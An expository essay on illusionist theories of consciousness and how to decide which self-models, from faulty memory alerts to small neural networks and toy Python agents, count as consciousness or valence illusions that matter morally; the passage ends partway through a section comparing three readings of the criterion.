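# Deciding which self-models count as consciousness illusions or valence illusions

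## What the illusions are and how the line-drawing problem arises

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality that experiences seem to have. Following Thomas Nagel, philosophers describe it by saying that there is "something it is like" to taste coffee or stub a toe. Most theories of consciousness assume that it exists and try to explain how a brain could give rise to it, a task that philosophers call the hard problem. Illusionists instead hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, and that it seems to exist because brains misrepresent their own processing.

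This question matters for ethics because many people think that a being is a moral patient, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, because it can feel. An illusionist can keep a version of this view by saying that a being is a moral patient because it has the illusion of feeling, or the illusion that things are good or bad. The illusionist must then say which internal states count as the right sort of illusion. This is difficult because even very simple systems, such as an ordinary office computer, can contain simplified and persistently wrong models of themselves. Almost nobody thinks that an office computer is a moral patient, so either the definition or this common intuition needs to be revised.

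### Illusionism, weak and strong

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2016) proposed the name "illusionism" and introduced the view with an analogy. Suppose a performer seems to move objects by thought alone. One observer might believe it and revise physics to include psychic forces, which is roughly the position of dualists about consciousness. A more cautious observer would also believe it, but would try to explain it with forces that physics already has, such as electromagnetism. Most physicalists treat consciousness this way, holding that felt qualities are real and physical. An illusionist would suspect a trick and try to find out how it was done.

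Philosophers call the supposed felt qualities of experience phenomenal properties, and traditionally describe them as ineffable, private, directly known and intrinsic (belonging to the experience itself, regardless of what it causes). Weak illusionists think these properties are real but only seem to have those features when we introspect, while strong illusionists think the properties don't exist.

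Frankish defends strong illusionism. His argument against weak illusionism uses his concept of a quasi-phenomenal property, a non-phenomenal physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. When someone looks at a tomato, for example, quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever feature of their brain state triggers an introspective representation of phenomenal redness. Strong illusionists think there is only this feature and its misrepresentation. Weak illusionists think phenomenal redness is something more, but Frankish doubts that anything more is left without ineffability, privacy and intrinsicness. If he is right, weak illusionism is either strong illusionism by another name or a form of realism that must still explain phenomenal consciousness.

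The difference matters for drawing lines. If weak illusionism is true, there is still a fact about which creatures have felt qualities, and that fact could settle who counts, even if it is hard to discover. There is no such fact if strong illusionism, which is what "illusionism" normally means, is true.

Illusionists replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and why the impression is so vivid. The inner representations that produce the illusion cannot themselves be phenomenally conscious, because the explanation would then rely on the kind of property that illusionists say does not exist. So illusionists must explain what makes a state represent phenomenal redness using only its causes, its effects, and its connections with other states. Frankish sketches some options and admits that a proper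 account is a major challenge.

Some philosophers, John Searle most bluntly, object that with consciousness the appearance is the reality, so if it seems to someone that they are having conscious experiences, then they are. Frankish replies that "seems" is ambiguous. If it means having an experience with a certain feel, then seeming to have the experience is having it, but no illusionist ever meant that. If it means representing oneself as having such an experience, then one can be wrong, as with any other representation. The reply is fine as far as it goes, but it depends entirely on there being a satisfactory account of representation. That account is missing, and anyone deciding which self-models count as illusions needs it too.

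### Illusions that survive correction

In this debate, an illusion is a false appearance that persists even after a person learns the truth, not just any false belief. The usual comparison is with the Müller-Lyer figure, which has two horizontal lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outward. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even after you measure both with a ruler and learn that they are equal. Psychologists call such an appearance cognitively impenetrable because a person's beliefs do not affect the process that generates it.

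Frankish thinks that the illusion of phenomenal consciousness behaves in the same way. Someone can accept the arguments for illusionism and find that a toothache seems exactly as it did before. They remain strongly disposed to make all the usual judgments about how it feels, though meditation or hypnosis may weaken this disposition a little. In a later paper, *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) gives this resistance to correction as the reason for using the word "illusion". Illusionists differ over whether the underlying representation is incorrect or merely incomplete, but *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* treats it as impenetrable either way.

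The comparison is imperfect in one respect. We can check the lines with a ruler, but, as the philosopher Derk Pereboom points out, we cannot check introspection from another vantage point or with a measuring instrument, as we can check vision. The toothache still seems real after we hear an argument that it is illusory, but a realist will say that this is because the argument is bad.

A **consciousness illusion** is a system's misrepresentation of its own processing as having phenomenal qualities. Someone looking at a tomato has one if their brain depicts a complicated visual state as containing a simple, private redness. A **valence illusion** is a system's representation that something is good or bad, or must continue or stop, in a way that makes it seem to matter to the system. Valence is the attractive or repulsive quality of a mental state, negative for pain and positive for pleasure.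 A toothache plausibly involves both illusions. Looking at a blank blue wall may involve much of the consciousness illusion and almost no valence. It is much less clear whether an animal could have the valence illusion alone.

"Illusion" is an awkward word in the second definition. If a toothache really is bad for the person who has it, a brain that represents it as bad is correct about that. The mistake, if there is one, is the impression that the badness is a simple felt quality, or that it exists in the world independently of anyone's reactions. The term is still useful because it picks out states in which things seem to matter and leaves open whether that impression is accurate.

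Both terms can be confused with related ideas. Diamantis (2021), in *Illusions of Affection*, argues that the pleasant or painful part of an experience is a second-order error, a misrepresentation of how things seem to us, so experiences that seem to hurt never actually do. This theory of human affect is much more specific than the definition above, which a system could meet even if Diamantis were wrong. People who chat with a language model and become convinced that it is conscious may also be under an illusion, but the illusion is theirs and not the model's. Simmons (2026), in *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, describes an illusion as a relation between a class of observers, a kind of misperception and a kind of phenomenon, which helps to distinguish these cases. In a consciousness illusion, the observer and the phenomenon belong to the same system, so a chatbot could fool every user without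 having any illusion about itself.

### Why the definition decides who counts

The philosopher François Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, explains why it would be hard for an illusionist to give up on consciousness as a source of value. Surgeons give drugs to prevent conscious pain, and nobody worries much about subliminal pain in the brain of an anaesthetised patient. People care what happens to dogs and pigs, but they care what happens to rocks only as a means to something else. Most people would justify these attitudes by appealing to phenomenal feel, which illusionists say does not exist.

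Kammerer sees three ways to respond. A nihilist accepts that only phenomenal states could have value and concludes that nothing does. A moderate says that phenomenal pain would have been bad in itself, and that the physical state people actually have is also bad, though probably less so. Kammerer thinks it would be an amazing coincidence if the two were always equally bad. A conservative denies that pain was ever bad because of its phenomenal feel, and must then explain what does make it bad. Kammerer thinks all three responses have serious drawbacks.

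Frankish takes the conservative route. An illusionist who says that pain has no phenomenal essence still accepts that people are in pain, just as Hippocrates still accepted that people had seizures when he said that epilepsy was not a divine affliction. Pain captures attention, disrupts thought, and produces fear and a desperate wish for relief, and on this account its badness lies in those reactions.

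Kammerer and Frankish disagree most sharply over an imaginary man called Piotr, who wakes every night in the worst pain conceivable, lies paralysed for an hour, and has forgotten everything by morning. Kammerer imagines a zombie twin who is physically identical to Piotr but has no phenomenal feeling, and asks whether the twin's nights are as bad. He doubts that they are, at least for anyone who thinks phenomenal pain would be bad in itself. Frankish answers that we imagine Piotr's pain by recalling a pain of our own, and if illusionism is true, that remembered pain was a functional state all along. Piotr and the twin are then in the same condition, and we have only added a theoretical interpretation to Piotr's. This seems right if illusionism is true, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't accept illusionism.

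Many illusionists keep the word "consciousness" and its moral importance but change what it refers to. In the 2016 paper, Frankish suggests that it can refer to states with quasi-phenomenal properties, which are by definition the properties that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. This makes the illusion part of the definition of consciousness. If consciousness in this sense is what makes a being a moral patient, then moral status depends on a creature's self-model, and specifically on whether the creature has the illusion or, on a looser reading, would have it if given the means to introspect.

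Frankish denies that the illusion gives experience its value, and writes that it "isn’t a value-conferring inner glow". In his view, introspection may add worries about one's health, or sources of comfort, and these can make a life better or worse overall, but an animal's first-order pain is already bad without it. He also expects no sharp boundary anywhere, and would rather ask how to care about a creature than whether to. The line-drawing problem is therefore most severe for people who think that the illusion itself is what matters. Frankish probably does not avoid the problem altogether, though, because even if he need not say which self-models count, he still has to say which reactions amount to pain, and simple systems have reactions too.

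### The faulty memory alert

The problem got its name in an online discussion of animal welfare. Two participants were arguing about nematodes, tiny roundworms that exist in enormous numbers. The best-studied species has 302 neurons. One participant, an illusionist, thought the illusions worth caring about were those in which things seem to matter, and doubted that nematodes had any. The illusionist conceded that there "could be an important line-drawing or trivial instantiation problem" over what counts as having a consciousness illusion or, in particular, a valence illusion. The other participant replied with an example about a computer.

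The computer has limited working memory and becomes very slow if running programs fill it, so it displays a warning whenever memory use passes 90%. The warning represents a fact about the machine that contains it, namely how much of its memory its tasks are using. The example's inventor likens this allocation of memory to "attention", in scare quotes, and the comparison is reasonable because both involve a limited resource that many jobs compete for.

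A check for whether memory use exceeds 90 percent is a very crude model of a computer's memory. At any moment, many processes hold blocks of memory of different sizes and for different purposes, and the pattern keeps changing. Adding the blocks up into a percentage discards nearly all of that detail, and the check then reduces the percentage to one bit. That bit is enough for a user who only has to decide whether to close the browser. Illusionists describe introspection in very similar terms. Frankish borrows Daniel Dennett's comparison with icons on a computer screen, which let people control the machine because they leave out how it works.

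Then the alert goes wrong. Memory use drops below 90%, but the warning stays up. The user dismisses it, and it returns a second later. It returns again after a restart, even though memory use is only 38%. The example doesn't give a cause, but an ordinary bug could produce this behavior. For instance, the alert program might read an old figure from a file on the disk instead of the current one. Neither closing the warning nor restarting the computer would change that file. The user can look up the correct figure on the same machine, but that figure can't reach the process that raises the alert. Similarly, the person with the ruler has the right belief about the two lines, but that belief can't reach the process that makes one of them look longer.

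If every simplified, inaccurate model of a system's own activity that persists despite correction were a consciousness illusion, the alert would be one. Requiring more inaccuracy would not solve this problem. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory traces the belief that one is conscious to a simplified model of one's own attention. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), he points out that the brain's internal models are never fully accurate. Inaccuracy therefore cannot distinguish consciousness illusions from other models.

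The full definition excludes the alert, because the alert only gets a quantity wrong, whereas a consciousness illusion must represent processing as having phenomenal qualities. But this exclusion depends on what it takes to represent something as phenomenal, which an illusionist can explain only in terms of causes, effects and connections. A modest requirement would be that the state presents its object as simple and gives no access to how it was arrived at. The alert comes uncomfortably close to meeting this, since it presents the memory as being in one undivided condition and contains nothing about how the program reached that result. A stricter requirement would be the whole human pattern, including its links to memory, emotion and puzzled talk about the redness of red. That would rule out the alert, but quite possibly every nonhuman animal as well.

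The line is even harder to draw for valence. The alert is a warning meant to get somebody to make something stop, so on an undemanding reading it already represents high memory use as bad. But the definition of a valence illusion also requires that the thing seem to matter to the system. The alert surely fails this requirement, because the message is for the user and nothing in the example gives the computer a stake in it. That judgment depends on the phrase "seem to matter to the system", though, which needs an explanation as badly as "phenomenal" did.

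The problem's double name covers two difficulties. A trivial instantiation occurs when a system meets the letter of a definition but almost nobody would accept it as an instance. Adding a condition usually deals with such a case. The line-drawing difficulty arises because the conditions people want to add, such as richer content or more influence on the rest of the system, come in degrees. There is no obvious point between the alert and a human brain at which a system has enough of them. Nobody in the exchange offered the alert as evidence that computers suffer. The person who came up with the example was sympathetic to stricter criteria, and admitted to not caring much, intuitively, about simplified models unlike those in animal brains.

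### What a line-drawer has to decide

A good first step for anyone who still wants a line is to test their own definition by building the smallest system that meets it and seeing whether the result is acceptable. The next step is to decide whether the moral criterion requires a system to actually produce the illusion, or only that it would produce one if connected to the right introspective machinery. This decision has to come early because a broad criterion may include so many systems that the other conditions hardly matter.

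Drawing the line also requires deciding when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. If the memory alert is not a model, we don't need to ask what it represents. If it is, we have to decide what content would make a self-model a consciousness illusion, and what content would make something seem good or bad to the system. These questions are separate because an animal might represent an injury as something that must stop without representing itself as having experiences.

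Researchers need answers to these questions before they can look for the illusions in animals and machines, because otherwise it is unclear what a given experiment is evidence of. Several definitions may well fit the evidence, some so narrow that few systems besides humans meet them and some broad enough to include worms, and choosing among them is partly a moral matter. If none of them gives a sharp line, people will still have to decide how to treat borderline creatures and machines.

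## Testing a definition by building the smallest system that meets it

To run this test, a person writes down a definition and designs the simplest system that satisfies every word of it. For example, a thermostat meets the definition "anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them". The person can then accept that thermostats qualify, add a condition that thermostats fail and test the longer definition, or give the definition up. Philosophers and neuroscientists have mostly used the test on definitions of consciousness itself. Only a few people have built anything with the illusion of consciousness in mind, so the older work on consciousness is the best guide to how these three responses turn out.

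### Rey's thinking machine

In *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness* (1983), the philosopher Georges Rey collected definitions of consciousness from psychobiology. One from 1966 equated consciousness with the ability to appreciate sensory information, react critically to it and accumulate memories. Another, from 1976, described a process that combines information from the senses into a single representation of the organism and its environment, then draws on memories and needs to generate emotional reactions and programs of behavior. Such proposals astonished Rey because almost any information-processing system more or less satisfies them. Computers, for example, exist to receive, combine and store information. One definition also mentioned comparing the results of an action with the intention and correcting mistakes, but the feedback mechanism in a homing rocket does that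 too.

One obvious objection is that the psychobiologists meant real perceptions and real intentions, which a rocket lacks. Rey also described a machine that would have these. It is a computer with a formal language to think in, rules for choosing among hypotheses based on its input, a decision theory with some basic preferences, sensors, and a way to carry out the actions it prefers. People would find it natural, and probably unavoidable, to explain the machine's behavior by its beliefs and preferences. Rey was willing to call it a thinking thing but not a conscious one, writing that the program "is just far too trivial".

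Rey also had an argument that avoids the test's usual weakness, because it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about machines. Psychologists routinely attribute elaborate thought to parts of the human mind whose workings people are unaware of. In one experiment, subliminal words in one ear biased how people understood ambiguous sentences in the other. If processes that people cannot report have the feature a definition requires, that feature is not enough for consciousness. This evidence comes from humans, who can tell us what they are conscious of, though someone could still insist that the hidden processes are conscious and merely cut off from speech.

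Rey concluded that there is good reason to say consciousness does not exist, which goes further than dropping a definition. As Pećnjak reconstructs the argument in *How to Eliminate Computational Eliminativism*, machines of this sort do what they do without consciousness, and basically the same theory explains human thought and behavior. Pećnjak thinks the argument fails. Smith (1988), in *Rey cogitans*, agrees that consciousness is a problem for anyone who identifies mental states with their causal roles, since it seems that something else could play the same role without being conscious. He observes that it would be convenient for such people if consciousness did not exist. An illusionist who accepts Rey's conclusion still has to explain why people have the illusion of consciousness when Rey's machine presumably doesn't, since nothing in the recipe gives the machine any view of its own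 processing.

### Networks of two to nine neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) applied the test to neuroscientific theories in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They asked how few neurons are needed for each brain process that scientists had proposed to explain consciousness.

Recurrence means that signals travel back as well as forward. Two neurons that connect to each other are recurrent, so if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, the pair is conscious. If synchronous firing is sufficient, three interconnected neurons are conscious when they fire in synchrony. Other theorists hold that conscious states are resonant states, in which neurons compete and the winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs for a few hundred milliseconds. The smallest version has three competing neurons, three input neurons and possibly a seventh to control vigilance (how good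 a match has to be). A theory based on loops of perception and action does worst, because a thermostat has such a loop, and a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron can do a thermostat's job.

The most demanding proposal was a measure of complexity by Tononi and Edelman. It requires a cluster of neurons with only loose connections to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues designed a network of nine neurons, in three groups of three. Making the connections between groups as weak as they liked took care of the looseness. For the rich repertoire, they let each neuron's state consist of *p* bits, so that it has $2^p$ possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. The total is

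$$100 + 50 + \dots + \frac{200}{2^p} = 200\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) \text{ milliseconds,}$$

which stays below 200 however large *p* is. With ten bits, three neurons settle on one of 1,024 states in under a fifth of a second. This does satisfy the measure, but the count of nine is a little misleading. A neuron with a thousand distinguishable states, which takes part in a vote lasting a fifth of a millisecond, is not a simple component, and much of the complexity has moved from the network into the neurons.

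People who don't want to call these networks conscious usually say that something else is needed, and attention is a popular candidate. Drivers handle most of a journey automatically, and on one theory they consciously see a road sign only when they attend to it to plan their route. But a small network can have attention in this sense if a second small group of neurons sends it one extra input. Requiring cognition doesn't help, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people can, presumably without consciousness, and experiments suggest that some human cognition is unconscious too. Requiring more neurons doesn't help either. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its two neighbors, and see no reason to think that the line is more likely to be conscious than three neurons in a row.

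They don't conclude that these features are irrelevant. Conscious perception seems to arise several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, and a single neuron's response fades much sooner, so something like recurrence has to keep the signal going. Recurrence is therefore necessary, much as a blood supply is, but this doesn't show what else is needed.

One could also accept the verdict and say that every small network has a tiny amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues respond by asking whether, when two three-neuron networks are joined, their two consciousnesses merge, stay separate, or give way to new ones based on new groupings of neurons. Unless they merge, it is hard to see why a person has one consciousness instead of an enormous number.

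The three proposed their argument as a benchmark for models of consciousness, and said they didn't see how computational approaches could pass it without appealing to something unspecific or mysterious. Their examples don't justify that much pessimism. Even a correct definition has a simplest system that meets it. That system is a problem for the definition only if it is absurdly small, and showing that every computational definition has this problem would require checking them all.

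### The criterion and the replies to it

Herzog later returned to the argument in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020), which sets out four criteria and applies them to 13 theories. One criterion concerns small networks. If supporters of a theory deny that small networks with its mechanism are conscious, the mechanism is not sufficient and they have to find the missing part. They should also check how much the missing part explains, because it may matter more than the original mechanism. If they accept that the networks are conscious, they need a rule for which systems qualify, and there is no data to test the rule at this scale. Experiments on consciousness rely on comparisons that nobody can run on three neurons, such as comparing trials in which people see a briefly flashed arrow with trials in which they miss it.

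Another of the criteria is that a theory should clearly predict which systems besides awake humans are conscious. This rules out an easy way to exclude the small networks, which is to describe the mechanism in such human terms that it applies only to humans.

Several theories have trouble meeting both demands at once. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts. That is general enough to apply to other creatures, but two outlying neurons and a small recurrent hub would satisfy it. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if the system represents itself as being in that state. If any second stage of computation counts as such a representation, any two-stage computer program is conscious. If only thoughts in the everyday human sense count, it is unclear which other creatures have them. Supporters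 of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system's parts integrate information, accept that two recurrently connected neurons are conscious.

Graziano's attention schema theory was the only openly illusionist theory of the 13. Doerig and colleagues thought that it probably escapes the small network argument, because the system must describe its attention as something ethereal, not just track where that attention is pointing. That plausibly takes a fair amount of complexity. But they found no clear account of what counts as modeling attention. If someone defined it computationally, for instance as a map of where the system is doing extra processing, they thought the small networks could become a problem again. So the theory's escape depends on requiring the model to depict attention as ethereal, which is the hardest requirement to state precisely.

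In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau answered with further conditions, which they consider to have been part of the theory all along. A mechanism must distinguish activity that the brain generated from activity that the outside world caused, and meaningful signals from noise. It must also pass the results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. A handful of neurons can't do all this. The answer works, but it depends mostly on the general reasoning system, a requirement that may exclude many animals along with the small networks. Michel and Lau also asked why Graziano's theory had been criticized so little, when a relatively simple artificial network could surely do what it describes to some degree. That is a fair question, and an illusionist who wants to exclude simple systems has to answer it.

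*Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) objects that the criteria are not neutral, because most of them concern whether systems are functionally equivalent, whereas scientific theories of consciousness are about mechanisms. This may be a good defense against some of the criteria, but it helps little with small networks, because two neurons in a loop have the recurrent mechanism itself and don't just behave like a recurrent system.

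Seth and Hohwy, in *Predictive processing as an empirical theory for consciousness science*, declined to offer a definition to test this way. They want researchers to map many biological mechanisms onto many properties of experience, instead of identifying consciousness with one process. This is a reasonable plan for a science, but it postpones the answer needed to decide who counts morally. In their *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021), Doerig, Schurger and Herzog reported broad agreement that a theory must explain the difference between conscious and unconscious cases. The other criteria, including the one about small networks, remained controversial.

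### Programs that find their own colors mysterious

Brian Tomasik, who publishes essays on ethics and consciousness on his website Reducing Suffering, wrote a short Python program to show how a machine might come to puzzle over the hard problem of consciousness. In a sample run, the program receives light with a wavelength of 662 and prints that it sees red, which reminds it of fire trucks. It then prints the question of whether it feels like something to see red, and the answer "yes". The next several lines express confusion about why seeing red feels like something, since perceiving a color seems easy to understand. The output ends with a plan to read more David Chalmers, the philosopher who made the hard problem famous.

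Inside the program, each color has an arbitrary code, such as "01" for green and "10" for blue. One function links the code to a word and another links it to an association, but no part of the program can analyze the codes or the processing behind them. Tomasik thinks something similar happens in people, in that whenever we ask ourselves whether an experience feels like something, our brains produce the thought that it does, and we can't see how they produced it. He stresses that the program is not built like an animal brain and only conveys the gist of the idea.

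Suppose someone defines a consciousness illusion as a state in which a system represents its perceptions as feeling like something and has no access to the reason. If printing a sentence counts as representing, Tomasik's program has the illusion. Most people will want to add that the sentence must mean something to the system. As far as the sample run shows, the rest of the program would work the same if a nonsense phrase replaced "feels like something". Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the same point about a program that increments a variable called "my_pain".

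The color codes have connections that would go wrong if someone moved them, whereas the output reveals no such connections for the sentence about feeling. Tomasik discusses the old philosophical question of whether one person's green could be another person's blue. Swapping only the program's codes for the two colors seems to change nothing, because the codes were arbitrary. Swapping the words as well would make the program associate "green" with the ocean. Swapping the associations too would make it connect light from grass with the ocean, which is a mistake about the world. Tomasik concludes that a color perception is nothing more than the operations involved in processing that color.

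The programmer Buck Shlegeris made a more careful attempt, which Muehlhauser (2017) explains in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*. Muehlhauser chose the theories, and Shlegeris wrote a Python agent that implements simplified versions of them. The agent accepts either a statement that it has "experienced" a certain color or a question.

Each color is a number from 0 to 255. For example, 20 stands for red and 21 for something very close to red. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 and 0 are neighbors. The agent stores the colors in the order they arrive. When someone asks a question, it sends everything it knows as logical axioms to Z3, a theorem prover that works out what follows from them. But for the colors, the axioms include only the sizes of the differences between them, not the stored numbers or any information about why they are missing.

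The agent can tell whether the first color was the same as the sixth by checking whether their difference is zero, and it can say whether the first was more like the second or the third. But if someone asks whether the fourth color was 20, Z3 finds that both the statement and its denial are consistent with the axioms, so the agent replies "I don't know". It still holds that each color has some absolute value. In Muehlhauser's terms, the agent judges its colors to be ineffable, meaning that each color is something in itself but the agent can say only how it compares with others. "Judges" here just means that Z3 returns this result. Chalmers had suggested that human colors seem ineffable for a similar reason: the brain discards the original detail before the information reaches the processes that produce speech, and those processes have no access to how that happened.

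The agent also allows for inverted spectra. Its knowledge includes the fact that other agents report the same relations among colors as it does, such as red being more like orange than like blue. On the question of whether two agents must have the same experience of a given hue, Z3 finds that the experiences could be the same or different. This is because adding 100 to every color number, going back to 0 after 255, leaves all the differences unchanged. Colors 20 and 30, for example, become 120 and 130, which are still ten apart. Any other whole number works as well as 100, so there are at least 256 ways of assigning the colors that Z3 cannot distinguish.

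Finally, the agent judges that it can't be wrong about its own experiences. The mechanism comes from Kammerer, who proposed that people have an innate theory of how perception works. According to this theory, we learn about the world through experiences, and an experience misleads us if it affects us just as an accurate one would but the thing it presents is absent, as with a mirage. To be misled about being in pain, someone would have to be in the same state as a person who is accurately aware of their pain, but without any pain. Under the innate theory, being in that state already involves having the pain, so this mistake is impossible.

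The agent reproduces three of the things people say when they are puzzled about consciousness, which is impressive for so small a program, but it is less clear that the agent has an illusion. Its colors do have absolute values, stored where the prover can't reach them, and another agent could have different values with the same differences between them. The agent doesn't know its own values, but it is right on both of these points. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the program would illustrate illusionism better if the agent were clearly mistaken about its infallibility, and says that he and Shlegeris decided against the extra work. Giving Z3 the missing number as an axiom would probably also end the agent's ignorance. A definition that requires a persistent error would therefore exclude the agent, while one that requires only an incomplete self-model with the right puzzled conclusions would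 include it.

Muehlhauser did not think the agent was close to being a moral patient, or that it answered the critics who say illusionist theories lack detail. He had hoped that increasingly elaborate agents would be built until researchers struggled to name a feature of human consciousness that the latest one lacked. The project made him less optimistic. Much of the code only supported the theorem prover, and he learned nothing about consciousness from it. He had guessed that turning a proposed mechanism into code would reveal something interesting about it perhaps 20% of the time, and he lowered that estimate. He also thought that explaining even ten mechanisms would take so long that few people would read the explanation.

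Shlegeris ran into a different limit, which is that the logic Z3 uses can't express claims about an agent's own reasoning. He mentions a theory that when people fail to perceive a feature in something, they mistakenly think they perceive its absence. This mistake is a promising source of a real illusion, because it would turn a lack of information about the brain's machinery into an impression that there is no machinery. Shlegeris's agent lacks that information too, but it can't make the mistake.

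### The puzzle-game hero

In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser had already tried building upwards in small steps. He argued that words such as "goal" and "self-model" are vague but computer code is precise, so it is useful to describe a program, ask whether it is a moral patient, then add a feature and ask again. He started with MESH: Hero, a puzzle game in which a player steers a hero around obstacles and enemies to an exit. If a bomb goes off near the hero, the game checks for a shield and, if there is none, replaces the hero with a picture of the hero lying under a gravestone. Muehlhauser was confident that nothing bad had happened. He then imagined six successive versions of the game.

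1. The hero finds its own way to the exit by searching through possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does.
2. It has information only about objects in its line of sight, and explores until it knows enough to plan a route.
3. Movement becomes smooth instead of jumping from tile to tile. Every millisecond, each object checks a "skin" ten pixels deep for collisions.
4. One in every hundred skin pixels becomes a nociceptor, a detector of harmful contact. A collision there triggers a reflex that moves the hero away at twice its normal speed.
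5. The hero gets a health score called SelfHealth, which starts at 1,000. A collision in the skin costs one point, a deeper one costs five, and at zero the hero dies.
6. The hero gets a "brain", a square of 50 by 50 pixels in its head. The nociceptors now send signals that travel to the brain, and the brain uses them to decide which way the hero should move.

Muehlhauser doesn't think any of the versions is conscious or a moral patient. Yet the sixth arguably meets several of the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used to argue that fish are conscious: nociceptors, signals that travel to a brain for processing, mental representations, and a rudimentary self-model in the form of the health score. Muehlhauser guesses that Braithwaite wouldn't call the hero conscious either, and asks what she means by these terms if the hero doesn't satisfy them. He asks similar questions of philosophers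 such as Carruthers, who holds that frustrating a being's desires can harm it if it believes they have been frustrated, even if it feels nothing. A hero with a stored goal of reaching the exit and a stored record of failure seems to qualify, unless "belief" means something more.

SelfHealth is about as crude a self-model as the memory alert, since both reduce a complicated condition to a single number. But the six versions test indicators of consciousness, and in none of them does the hero represent its own processing as private or ineffable. An illusionist would want a seventh version that connects the hero's nociceptive signals to a reasoning system like the one in Shlegeris's agent, so that the hero could rank its injuries by how bad they were but could not say what the badness consisted of. Someone who feels nothing for the sixth hero or for the color agent may well feel nothing for the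 combination, but they should then be able to say what is still missing.

Muehlhauser says he can keep adding features in his head for a long time without changing his mind. He begins to worry when the program becomes too complicated for him to follow, for instance if a very large neural network has learned to control the hero from raw pixels over millions of games. He also begins to worry when he can follow the program and it seems to capture the details of his own experience fairly fully. He has a rough sketch of such a program but describes it as very speculative and gives it little weight.

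Being unable to follow a program is a reason to be less sure about it, but it can't be a condition in a definition, because how hard a program is to follow depends on who is reading it. A close match with human experience could be a condition, but it would be a demanding one, and a program could fail it simply by being unlike a person.

### How far to trust the verdict

If a system meets the definition but is not conscious, the definition is not sufficient. Whether a system meets the definition is often easy to check, and in the best cases somebody can count the neurons. The judgment that it is not conscious rests almost entirely on intuition. Herzog and colleagues describe their networks as ones "to which one would not like to assign consciousness", but they express reluctance there without showing that the networks lack consciousness. A supporter of integrated information theory who does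 assign consciousness to them has made no mistake that anyone can identify.

We have some reason to distrust the reluctance to call small systems conscious. Small systems have no faces and don't cry out, but the reluctance may owe a lot to how easy they are to understand. If people deny consciousness to anything whose workings they can follow, they would also deny it to a human brain once neuroscience had made it equally easy to follow. Illusionists should be especially worried about this, because illusionism implies that a complete account of the brain would describe only more of the kind of processing that seems so unimpressive in a thermostat. Muehlhauser's other worry is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that at least one person's intuitions can respond to what a program does even when nothing about it is mysterious.

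A realist about consciousness treats the intuition that three neurons "don't count" as a guess about a hidden fact, which could be false. An illusionist thinks there is no such fact, and that someone who says three neurons don't count is deciding which systems to care about, or predicting what they would decide. Muehlhauser treats his verdicts as predictions of what he would value if he knew more and had thought for longer. On this view, a person can still use the test to reject a definition, because someone who won't accept a definition's consequences doesn't really hold it. But the rejection applies only to that person, and someone with wider sympathies may keep the definition.

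Muehlhauser suggested a way to find out how widely people share such verdicts. A programmer would write many versions of a program like the hero, publish all the code, and explain each version to a meeting of consciousness researchers and moral philosophers. After each explanation, they would vote silently on whether that version was conscious and whether it was a moral patient. Public debates would follow some months later. The survey could show whether people change their minds at the same step and give the same reason, but it couldn't show that the majority was right.

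Even if the votes were unanimous, the test would catch only definitions that include too much. It can't catch a definition that only adult humans satisfy, because no small system meets it. Someone who relies on this test alone will have reason to add conditions but never to remove them, and could exclude fish, infants and perhaps dogs without the test revealing a mistake. A companion test would check that each new condition still includes the creatures that almost everyone agrees count.

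## Whether the illusion must occur or only be possible

A dog with a broken leg whimpers, guards the leg and can't settle, but it may never form any view about its own pain. If moral status depends on an illusion, the dog might count because it has the illusion, or because it would have it if its brain had some additional mechanisms. The second criterion includes far more creatures than the first, and might include everything.

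The illusionist in the online discussion about nematodes eventually distinguished three versions of the criterion, all of them about the belief that something matters. A system is conscious in a morally relevant way if and only if:

1. connecting it to the right introspective process and the right belief-forming process would produce that belief (the *added-introspection* reading);
2. connecting it to the right belief-forming process alone would produce that belief (the *added-belief* reading);
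3. it already generates that belief (the *actual-belief* reading).

An introspective process here is one that monitors or models the system's own states. If the dog's brain registers the injury and drives the whimpering but contains no model of these reactions, the dog qualifies only under the added-introspection reading. If its brain does model the reactions, but the model never reaches the process that forms the dog's beliefs, the dog also qualifies under the added-belief reading. If the model leads the dog to believe that something is wrong and must stop, the dog qualifies under all three readings.

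The illusionist started with the added-belief reading and moved tentatively to the actual-belief reading. The worry was that anything at all might matter if the added processes are allowed to produce the illusion entirely by themselves.

### Where Frankish, Graziano and Humphrey stand

The same participant thought that Frankish explicitly held something like the added-introspection reading, that Graziano held one of the other two, and that the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey held the actual-belief reading. Their theories fit these labels only roughly, partly because all three thinkers mainly aim to explain why people think they are conscious.

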